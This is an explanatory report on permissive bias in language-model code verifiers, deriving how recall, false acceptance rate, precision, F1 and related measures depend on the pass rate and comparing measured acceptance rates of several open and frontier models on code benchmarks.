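# Permissive bias in language-model code verifiers: how high recall coexists with low precision

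## What a code verifier is and how its mistakes are counted

A code verifier is a language model that reads a programming problem and a program, then judges whether the program solves the problem. It does not run the program unless someone gives it extra tools. Developers use verifiers to choose among several attempts at one task, or to filter the data on which they train other models. Many verifiers approve nearly all correct programs but also a large share of wrong ones, a tendency called permissive bias. When correct programs are rare, most of the programs such a verifier approves are wrong.

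### Inputs and outputs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that judge code, describes the input as a single prompt containing a programming task, a response and an instruction. The response is the candidate, one attempted solution to the task. The instruction is a question, such as whether the implementation is correct. Most candidates also come from language models, sometimes from the same model that judges them.

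A verifier's output can be a simple verdict of correct or incorrect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a solution and returns 0 or 1. The models in that study reason in writing before they answer "correct" or "incorrect". In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), the model must answer Yes or No without reasoning first, in a single token (the unit in which a language model produces text), and the verdict is whichever answer has the higher probability.

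Some verifiers keep the numerical score behind the verdict. *R2E-Gym* (2025), which trains a verifier for changes to software repositories, calculates this score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) add a layer to the language model that outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of using the words. They interpret this score as the probability that the candidate passes all its tests.

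Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold. A candidate with a score of 0.6 is accepted at a threshold of 0.5 and rejected at 0.8. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, for correct and wrong candidates alike.

### Why not run the tests?

People usually test a program by running it on inputs whose correct output is known. But Jin and Chen (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that many real code reviews have only the code and a description in ordinary language, without a comprehensive test suite or a formal specification.

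Where tests exist, running them can be slow. Orlanski and colleagues timed a full test suite and two scoring models on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, using hardware that costs about the same to rent. The test suite processed 2.95 programs per second, while the two models processed 22.5 and 52.5. The speedup depends on how heavy the tests are. On short programs for school arithmetic problems, the tests ran at 88 programs per second and the larger model at 114. The larger model was also less accurate than the full suite on CodeContests. When selecting the best of 64 candidates, the suite picked a correct program 20.7% of the time and the model 6.3%.

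Running code from whole repositories also takes set-up work, since each task may need its own sandbox (an isolated environment), as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes. The sandbox is partly for safety, because a program of unknown origin can delete files or send data elsewhere when it is run, but not when it is only read.

### The test suite as answer key

Researchers still need tests to measure how good a verifier is. By convention, a candidate gets the test-suite label "correct" if it passes every test in the reference suite and "wrong" if it fails any. Campos and colleagues run the tests only to produce these labels, not to help the verifier.

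A test suite can label an incorrect program correct, because a finite list of tests checks only a sample of the program's behaviour. Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year, and a candidate program checks only whether the year is divisible by four. It gives the right answer for 2020, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong answer for 1900. If no test includes a century year, the suite will label the program correct.

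Researchers in automated program repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes the original test suite and "correct" if it also behaves like the developer's intended fix. A plausible patch that isn't correct is "overfitting" (*ComPass*, 2026). *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of ten repair tools in which most of the patches were overfitting. Lucky passes are probably less common among programs whose authors never saw the tests, because repair tools search for a patch until the tests pass. Verifier studies still mostly treat test results as the truth, so their error rates are only as reliable as the test suite.

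### The four outcomes

Take 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are correct. A verifier accepts 95 of the correct ones and 540 of the 900 wrong ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong candidates | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

Every measure of the verifier comes out of these four cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
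|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (π) | Share of candidates that are correct | 100/1,000 = 0.10 |
| Acceptance rate | Share of all candidates that the verifier accepts | 635/1,000 = 0.635 |
| Recall (r), or true positive rate | Share of correct candidates that it accepts | 95/100 = 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate (f), or false positive rate | Share of wrong candidates that it accepts | 540/900 = 0.60 |
| Precision | Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 95/635 = 0.15 |
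| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.26 |
| Discrimination | r − f | 0.35 |
| Verifier gain | Precision minus pass rate | 0.05 |

The same verifier can have a high recall of 0.95 and a low precision of 0.15. Precision depends heavily on the pass rate, while r and f describe how the verifier treats correct and incorrect candidates.

A verifier can be compared with the accept-all baseline, which calls every candidate correct. The baseline's recall is 1, its precision equals the pass rate (0.10 here), and its F1 is 0.18. The verifier gain measures how much a real verifier improves on that precision. Lu and colleagues, who introduced the measure, were thinking of systems that generate solutions until the verifier accepts one. In the long run, the share of correct answers from such a system approaches the verifier's precision. In the example, the verifier has 95% recall, but a user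 who keeps only the programs it accepts gets just 15 correct ones in every hundred, compared with 10 under the baseline.

Precision, recall and F1 all leave out the 360 wrong candidates that the verifier rejects. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, criticizes the three measures in general for this omission. If the verifier were given 9,000 more wrong candidates and rejected them all, its false acceptance rate would drop from 0.60 to about 0.05, but its precision, recall and F1 would not change.

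### Weak discrimination and a lean towards "yes"

A verifier might accept 540 wrong programs for either of two reasons. It may be poor at telling correct programs from wrong ones, or it may tell them apart tolerably well but approve whenever the evidence is mixed. People often confuse these two faults, though they need different remedies.

Discrimination, r − f, measures how well a verifier tells correct programs from incorrect ones. Powers calls it informedness, and medical statisticians call it Youden's index. It is zero when the verdict carries no information about correctness, as with a coin toss, which accepts half of the correct programs and half of the incorrect ones, or the accept-all baseline, which accepts every program.

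The lean is a comparison between the two kinds of error. A verifier has a permissive bias if it accepts wrong candidates more often than it rejects correct ones, that is, if f is greater than 1 − r. It has a restrictive bias if it rejects correct candidates more often than it accepts wrong ones. In the example f is 0.60 and 1 − r is 0.05, so the lean is strongly permissive. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses the same comparison for models that check answers about medical images, and found the permissive pattern in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. (Powers uses the word "bias" for something else, the plain acceptance rate.)

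Here are four imaginary verifiers, all judging the same 1,000 candidates:

| Verifier | r | f | Discrimination | Lean | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Permissive | 0.15 |
| Its mirror image | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Restrictive | 0.47 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | None | 0.10 |
| Sharp but permissive | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | Permissive | 0.52 |

The coin toss is useless even though it has no lean, while the last verifier is quite good despite its permissive lean. The top two discriminate equally well. The restrictive one has three times the precision of the other, but it rejects 60 of the 100 correct programs.

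Real verifiers vary in much the same way. Campos and colleagues had two openly downloadable models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs for BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries, and then judge their own work. Calculated from the paper's pass rates, acceptance rates and balanced accuracy (the mean of r and 1 − f), the results are about r = 0.82 and f = 0.65 for Qwen3-Coder, and about r = 0.55 and f = 0.32 for gpt-oss. Both discriminate weakly (r − f is 0.17 and 0.23), but Qwen3-Coder leans towards accepting programs and gpt-oss leans somewhat towards rejecting them. The comparison is rough, since each model judged different programs and gpt-oss had to answer without its usual reasoning. In one of Jin and Chen's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o discriminated well but leaned towards rejection. Asked for a bare yes or no on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems,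 it rejected 26% of the correct solutions and accepted only 2% of the buggy ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying perception, separates the two faults more carefully. It supposes that the verifier has an internal score for each candidate, that the scores of correct and wrong candidates form two bell curves of equal width, and that the verifier accepts everything above a cutoff. The distance between the curves is d′, and the position of the cutoff relative to their midpoint is the criterion, c:

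d′ = z(r) − z(f)  and  c = −½[z(r) + z(f)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A negative c means a permissive bias, by exactly the definition above. For the example, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.39 and c is −0.95. Now slide the cutoff to the midpoint and leave the curves alone. Recall falls to 0.76, false acceptance falls to 0.24, and r − f rises from 0.35 to 0.51. So a strong lean can itself depress r − f, which describes the verdicts as issued. If the bell curves are a fair approximation, d′ comes closer to the ability behind them.

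Experiments outside code have changed how readily models accept answers, with no clear effect on how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. The explanations lowered the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points for wrong answers and about 11 for correct ones. The criterion shifted towards acceptance, while average d′, the measure of discrimination, showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of this shift.

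For the same reason, one error rate is not enough to assess a verifier. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check mathematical solutions, sometimes after an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. With that exchange in context, the rate at which the models wrongly flagged correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. That drop could mean that the models had become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, or only that they had become more lenient. The researchers also tested the models on solutions with errors and, after statistical correction, found a shift in the criterion in 13 of the 15 combinations and a change in d′ in none. Their test for d′ was only half as sensitive, so it could have missed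 a small gain in discrimination.

### Which class counts as positive

Precision and recall refer to one class, called "positive", and the choice of class is a convention. The definitions above treat "correct" as the positive class, as Jin and Chen do. Papers on finding bugs usually do the reverse. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) counts vulnerable functions as positive, and in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) precision is the share of code flagged as buggy that is buggy.

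Under that convention, the verifier's precision on the 1,000 candidates is 0.99, because 360 of the 365 it rejects are wrong. Its recall is 0.40, because it rejects 360 of the 900 wrong candidates. Changing the convention has moved the same verifier, on the same programs, from high recall and low precision to low recall and high precision, and raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.57. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) gives a worked example in which F1 was the only one of five measures to change when the labels were swapped. Discrimination does not change, because (1 − f) − (1 − r) equals r − f.

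This means that "high recall, low precision" in a bug-detection paper describes a tool that rejects too much. *SBVUL* (2026), a vulnerability detector, flags 94% of vulnerable functions when it runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but also 54% of functions that developers have patched. With "correct" as the positive class, r is 0.46 and f is about 0.06, which is a restrictive bias. The trivial baseline also changes, from accepting every program to rejecting every program. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that calling every function vulnerable gives a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set.

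Even papers on the same task can define a true positive in opposite ways. Two papers from March 2026 both evaluate tools that sort correct patches from overfitting ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026), a true positive is an overfitting patch that the tool flags, whereas for Williams and colleagues it is a correct patch that the tool accepts.

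## Why precision falls with the pass rate while recall stays high

Recall depends only on how a verifier treats correct candidates, so adding wrong ones cannot lower it. Precision also depends on the ratio of correct to wrong candidates, so the same verifier can have high precision on easy problems and very low precision on hard ones, where fewer candidates are correct.

### The precision formula

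Suppose a verifier judges N candidates, of which πN are correct. It accepts a share r of the correct ones, which makes πrN correct acceptances, and a share f of the (1 − π)N wrong ones, which makes (1 − π)fN false acceptances. Precision is the correct acceptances divided by all acceptances. N cancels, leaving

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Recall is the πrN correct acceptances divided by the πN correct candidates. Here the pass rate cancels as well, and only r remains.

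The relationship is easier to see in odds. Dividing the correct acceptances by the false ones gives

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f.

The left side is the odds that an accepted candidate is correct. The prior odds, π / (1 − π), are the odds before verification, and an acceptance multiplies them by r/f. The example verifier from the previous section, with r = 0.95 and f = 0.60, multiplies the odds by 1.58. If one candidate in ten is correct, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 1.6 to 9, so most accepted candidates are still wrong.

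Higher recall barely improves precision. Since r cannot exceed 1, a verifier with f = 0.60 can multiply the odds by at most 1.67. At a 10% pass rate, perfect recall would raise the example's precision from 0.150 to 0.156, whereas halving f to 0.30 would raise it to 0.26.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same formula for classifiers in general and notes that precision tends to zero as positive cases become rare, unless f is zero. To test the formula, he measured a simple classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, predicted its precision with only 500 positives, and then measured it on that mix. The predicted and measured curves agreed well.

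The odds form can be used to convert a published precision figure to another pass rate, even if the paper gives neither r nor f. A precision of 0.61 at a 50% pass rate corresponds to odds of 1.56. At a 10% pass rate the prior odds are one-ninth as large, so the odds fall to 0.174 and the precision to 0.15. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes restating precision and F1 at a fixed reference ratio of positives to negatives so that scores from different datasets can be compared.

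### One verifier at three pass rates

F1 follows from the same quantities:

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π).

Setting r and f to 1 gives the F1 of the accept-all baseline, 2π / (1 + π). Here is the example verifier at three pass rates:

| Pass rate | Recall | Acceptance rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of accept-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.635 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
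| 90% | 0.95 | 0.915 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Nothing about the verifier changes between the rows. Its precision goes from 0.15 to 0.93 only because the candidates get better.

Precision also falls for much better classifiers if positives are rare enough. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) fix recall at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.10. Precision then drops from 0.889 when half the cases are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report the same effect in citation checking. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91% of fabricated references, but only 2.6% of its flags would be right if 2% of references were fabricated.

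A single precision figure for a whole benchmark can hide low precision on hard problems. Suppose half the candidates come from easy problems with a 90% pass rate and half from hard problems with a 10% pass rate. The pooled pass rate is 50%, and the example verifier's pooled precision is 0.61. But its precision is 0.15 on the hard problems, where a user most needs a filter.

These calculations hold r and f fixed while the pass rate changes. In practice, both may change with it, because problems that are hard to solve may also be hard to judge. Campos and colleagues report figures that imply Qwen3-Coder accepted about 31% of its wrong programs on one benchmark and 65% on another. The formula holds in both cases, but predicting precision requires values of r and f measured on candidates like those the verifier will face.

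### How low the false acceptance rate must be

Solving the odds equation for f gives the highest false acceptance rate compatible with a target precision P:

f ≤ r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P.

With r = 0.95, the limits are:

| Pass rate | For 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0096 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.106 | 0.012 | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.106 | 0.0096 |
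| 90% | any | 0.95 | 0.086 |

In the middle cell of the second row, one candidate in ten is correct and the target is for nine in ten accepted programs to be correct. To meet that target, the verifier can accept at most about 1.2% of the wrong candidates, or 10 out of 900, but the example verifier accepts 540.

Raising the cutoff on its score would not close that gap. If the bell-curve model from the previous section holds, the example verifier has a d′ of 1.39, and it reaches 90% precision at this pass rate only with a cutoff that rejects more than 98% of the correct programs. Keeping recall at 0.95 as well would take a d′ of about 3.9, which means the verifier would have to get much better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

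### When accepting everything scores higher

At a 90% pass rate, the example verifier has an F1 of 0.942, slightly lower than the 0.947 obtained by accepting every candidate. Someone who saw only the 0.942 would probably think the verifier was very good.

Comparing the two F1 formulas shows where they cross. The verifier beats the baseline only if

π < (r − f) / (1 − f),

which for the example is 87.5%. The programs it rejects explain why. Out of 1,000 candidates at a 90% pass rate, it rejects 45 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. At a 10% pass rate it rejects 5 correct ones and 360 wrong ones.

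Flach and Kull show in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that any classifier whose precision or recall is below the share of positives has a lower F1 than one that labels everything positive. A strict verifier's recall can easily be that low. At a 90% pass rate, a verifier that never accepts a wrong program but rejects 15% of the correct ones has a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.92, which is lower than the F1 from accepting every program.

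Random guessing also earns a higher F1 the more often it accepts. Flach and Kull give the F1 of a classifier that says "positive" at random with probability p, and it rises steadily with p. At a 50% pass rate, a coin toss scores 0.50 and accepting everything scores 0.67, though neither method uses any information about whether the code is correct. An F1 score for a code verifier therefore means little until the reader compares it with 2π / (1 + π), the F1 of accepting everything when the pass rate is π.

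### What happens when developers tune for F1

Developers who turn a verifier's scores into verdicts often try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, work out where that threshold lies. Their simplest result assumes calibrated scores, meaning that of the candidates with a score of 0.3, 30% are correct. In that case a verifier maximises F1 by accepting every candidate whose score is at least half of the best F1 it can attain. (Flach and Kull credit an earlier paper, by Zhao and colleagues in 2013, with the first proof.)

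F1 equals 2C / (A + K), where C is the number of correct candidates accepted, A is the number of all candidates accepted and K is the number of all correct candidates. Accepting one more candidate, with probability s of being correct, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, or equivalently if s is greater than F1/2. A verifier that accepts candidates from the highest score down should therefore stop when s falls to half the F1 it has reached.

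The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best attainable F1, so it cannot exceed 0.5, and it falls as the attainable F1 falls. Unless the verifier is perfect, tuning for F1 means accepting some programs that are more likely wrong than right.

Applied to the example verifier, again with two bell curves and a d′ of 1.39, the rule gives these settings:

| Pass rate | Best F1 | Threshold | r | f | Precision |
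|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

At a 90% pass rate, the F1-optimal verifier accepts 83% of wrong programs, and its F1 is 0.004 higher than that of a verifier that accepts every program. Putting the cutoff midway between the two bell curves raises precision to 0.97 but lowers F1 to 0.85, well below that of accepting every program, so a developer choosing between the two cutoffs by F1 would pick the permissive one.

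With the settings tuned at a 90% pass rate, the verifier's precision on harder problems with a 10% pass rate would be 0.12, barely better than the 0.10 it would get with no filter.

Tuning for F1 does not always produce a permissive bias, though. In the first row of the table, the verifier rejects half the correct programs and accepts only 8% of the wrong ones, which is a restrictive bias by the definition used here. It is lenient only in the sense that it accepts programs whose chance of being correct is as low as 22%, and three in five of the programs it accepts are wrong. Tuning for F1 pushes strongly towards a permissive bias when most candidates are correct, or when the verifier can hardly tell correct programs from wrong ones.

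In the extreme case, the verifier gives every candidate the same score. Lipton and colleagues prove that accepting everything then maximises expected F1, whatever the pass rate. They saw a similar effect when they used a vocabulary of 26,853 terms to label medical articles by subject. They set a separate threshold for each label to maximise F1 averaged over labels. The model had almost no useful information about some very rare labels, so their thresholds fell close to zero, and the system applied labels such as "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. A developer who sets a separate threshold for each group of programming problems to maximise the average F1 could also end up with near-zero thresholds for the hardest groups.

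Under this rule, whether the verifier should accept a program also depends on the other programs in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1, which counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same item counts as negative. This may be acceptable for ranking search results, but a program's correctness does not depend on the rest of the batch.

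Small samples add noise, which can make a verifier too strict instead of too permissive. For a verifier whose scores carry no information, Lipton and colleagues calculate that developers risk choosing a threshold that is far too high if they have fewer than about (1 − π)/π² examples, where π is the pass rate. This is 90 examples at a 10% pass rate and 9,900 at a 1% pass rate. In general, they recommend reporting precision and recall separately, since the pair is more informative than F1 alone.

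### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Other summary measures include correct rejections, which F1 leaves out. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + r − f)/2, so it ranks verifiers in the same order as discrimination does. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels, each coded as 0 or 1.

| Measure, for the example verifier | 10% pass rate | 50% | 90% |
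|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 0.455 | 0.675 | 0.895 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

A verifier that rejected everything would be 90% accurate at a 10% pass rate, about twice the example's figure, and one that accepted everything would be 90% accurate at a 90% pass rate, slightly better than the example. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that accuracy rises with the share of positives whenever a model classifies positives more accurately than negatives. For a code verifier, this condition, r > 1 − f, is equivalent to a permissive bias. A permissive verifier therefore looks more accurate on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, and the reverse is true of a restrictive verifier.

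Balanced accuracy does not change with the pass rate. It is 0.5 for both the accept-all baseline and a coin toss, so a score of 0.675 is 0.175 above either.

The Matthews correlation does move. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, write it as r − f multiplied by a correction for imbalance:

Matthews correlation = (r − f) × √[π(1 − π) / (a(1 − a))],

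where a is the acceptance rate. It has the same sign as r − f, so unlike F1 it cannot make a verifier that is worse than chance look good. Baygin and colleagues have a striking example. A classifier gets 90 of 100 positives right and all 10 negatives wrong. Its F1 is 0.90 and its Matthews correlation is −0.10. For the accept-all baseline the usual formula gives zero divided by zero, so the measure is undefined just where a comparison would be most useful.

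Researchers disagree about which of the two to prefer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for balanced accuracy when comparing models whose answers a judge marks. The acceptance rate equals f + (r − f)π, so a judge multiplies any true difference in pass rate by r − f. With the example verifier, two code generators with pass rates of 10% and 50% would get acceptance rates of 63.5% and 77.5%, so a 40-point gap would look like a 14-point gap.

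In a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, Collot and colleagues picked one of three random judges by its score on a labelled test set, then checked whether the chosen judge was the best of the three at ranking five models. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew the judges' true and false positive rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so many judges were worse than chance, and the exact gaps may not carry over to real verifiers.

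The best choice of verifier also depends on its purpose. Collot and colleagues describe two judges looking for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contain one. Judge A catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags about 15% of harmless responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags about 8%. A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) and is the better choice for comparing models. But 41% of B's flags are correct, compared with only 32% of A's. A developer who wants to filter programs and can easily generate more has good reason to prefer a verifier like B.

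Chicco and colleagues favour the Matthews correlation because it is high only when precision and the share of rejections that are correct are also high. They concede that it means little if the share of positives in the test set is arbitrary. This is a serious limitation for code benchmarks, because researchers often choose how many wrong programs to include. Chicco and colleagues also accept that no single number can replace the three that matter, which are π, r and f in this report's notation.

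### Verifier gain

The example verifier has a verifier gain (precision minus the pass rate) of 0.05 at a 10% pass rate, 0.11 at 50% and 0.03 at 90%.

The gain in precision over the pass rate is small when few candidates are correct, because false acceptances far outnumber correct ones, and when nearly all are correct, because there is little left to improve. With r/f = 1.58, the gain reaches its maximum of 0.114 at a pass rate of about 44%, so this verifier adds at most about 11 points however a user selects the problems.

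This variation occurs even though the verifier stays the same. Flach and Kull rescale precision so that the accept-all baseline scores 0 and perfect precision scores 1, using a harmonic scale to match the harmonic mean in F1. Their "precision gain" equals 1 − f/r, which is 0.37 for the example at every pass rate. Precision gain is better for describing a verifier, while plain verifier gain is better for deciding whether to use one on a particular set of candidates.

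Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvements by pairing each of 12 models as a solver with each of the 12 as a verifier. The solver made up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. The predicted gains correlated with the measured ones, much more strongly with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts.

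Substituting the precision formula into the definition shows what a lean towards acceptance costs:

verifier gain = π(1 − π)(r − f) / acceptance rate.

For a given pass rate and discrimination, the gain is inversely proportional to the acceptance rate. At a 10% pass rate, the example verifier accepts 63.5% of candidates and has a gain of 0.05. Its mirror image from the previous section, which discriminates equally well, accepts 8.5% and has a gain of 0.37. Gain does not measure recall, however. A verifier that accepted one correct program and rejected everything else would have a gain of 0.90, the highest possible at that pass rate.

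## How acceptance varies with the model, the benchmark and the prompt

Measured values of r and f differ so much between studies that no single pair describes language models in general. Some recent models accept more than nine in ten wrong programs, while others reject more than half of the correct ones. The same model can also lean towards accepting programs on one set of problems and towards rejecting them on another.

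### Two models judging their own programs

Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss judge their own programs with a one-token Yes or No. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers removed duplicates before the judging. They started gpt-oss's final answer for it so that it would skip its usual reasoning.

The problems came from BigCodeBench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic contest problems. The researchers also tested both models on LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to May 2025 in Python, C++ and Java.

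For each set the paper gives the pass rate, the acceptance rate and the balanced accuracy. Rearranging two formulas from the previous section turns these numbers into r and f:

r − f = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1  and  f = acceptance rate − π(r − f).

On BigCodeBench, 40.2% of Qwen3-Coder's programs passed. The model accepted 71.7% of all its programs, and its balanced accuracy was 58.3%. Its recall r therefore exceeds its false-positive rate f by 2 × 0.583 − 1 = 0.166, which gives f = 0.717 − 0.402 × 0.166 = 0.65 and r = 0.82. In the table below, the pass and acceptance rates come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from its figures in the same way.

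| Model and problems | Pass rate | Acceptance rate | r | f | Precision | F1 | F1 of accept-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 71.7% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 58.3% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-Coder, recent, Python | 41.7% | 44.1% | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Coder, recent, C++ | 24.0% | 32.5% | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
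| Qwen3-Coder, recent, Java | 37.5% | 31.2% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 42.6% | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 80.4% | 44.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss, recent, Python | 76.8% | 37.6% | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| gpt-oss, recent, C++ | 68.4% | 35.1% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss, recent, Java | 59.8% | 38.6% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

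Only the first two rows show a permissive bias. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepts about two-thirds of its wrong programs. Of the programs it accepts, 46% are correct, compared with 40% without filtering. On LiveCodeBench, its recall is almost the same, but it accepts wrong programs at less than half the rate, so filtering raises precision by 21 percentage points.

gpt-oss leans towards rejection on all five sets. On LiveCodeBench, four in five of its programs are correct and it rejects half of those. Its F1 there is 0.64, far below the 0.89 from accepting everything, even though its precision is nine points above the pass rate.

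Acceptance also varies with the programming language. When Qwen3-Coder moves from Python to C++ on the recent problems, its recall on its own programs falls from 0.72 to 0.53, while its false acceptance rate hardly changes. The model wrote a new set of programs in each language, so differences between the programs may account for some of the drop.

The C++ row also shows why comparing the acceptance rate with the pass rate is a poor test for permissive bias. By the definition used here, Qwen3-Coder is restrictive on C++, because it rejects 47% of the correct programs and accepts only 26% of the wrong ones. Yet it accepts 32.5% of its C++ programs when only 24.0% are correct. Most of the 1,448 candidates are wrong, so it makes more false acceptances than false rejections, about 285 against 162.

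Campos and colleagues also let gpt-oss reason before judging 498 candidates from the recent problems, which took a median of about 1,100 tokens per candidate. Balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, so r − f rose from about 0.25 to 0.36. They give no acceptance rate for this run, so it is unclear whether reasoning also reduced the model's tendency to reject candidates.

### Recent frontier models

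The largest differences between models appear in a test of much stronger models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) created a benchmark from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Coding agents carry out 20 change requests in a row on each stretch of history, and hidden tests check each result. In a separate experiment, a model accepts or rejects a finished implementation without being told who wrote it.

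| Reviewing model | Correct accepted (r) | Wrong accepted (f) | r − f, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.4% | 94.8% | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.8% | 92.9% | 5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.5% | 92.4% | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.8% | 90.5% | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 88.9% | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2% | 77.0% | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58.5% | 54.9% | 3.6 |
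| GPT-6.1 | 42.9% | 41.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.6% | 40.4% | 1.2 |

The models from Anthropic (Claude), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) accept nearly everything. OpenAI's three models are much stricter, and the two newer ones have a slight restrictive bias. Their strictness does not help, because they reject correct and wrong work at nearly the same rate. Averaged over the ten models, the verdict is right 53% of the time.

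Skill at writing code does not explain why some models accept more wrong code than others. As agents on the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra completed 73% and 75% of requests. As reviewers, however, one accepted 93% of the wrong implementations and the other accepted 40%.

Claude Opus 5.5 is best at telling correct work from incorrect work, but its verdict would still be of little use where correct work is rare. At a 10% pass rate, its r and f would give a precision of 0.12.

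This test is probably unusually hard. The agents in the benchmark usually submit a change after their own tests have passed. If the wrong implementations come from these submissions, that testing has already removed the obvious mistakes.

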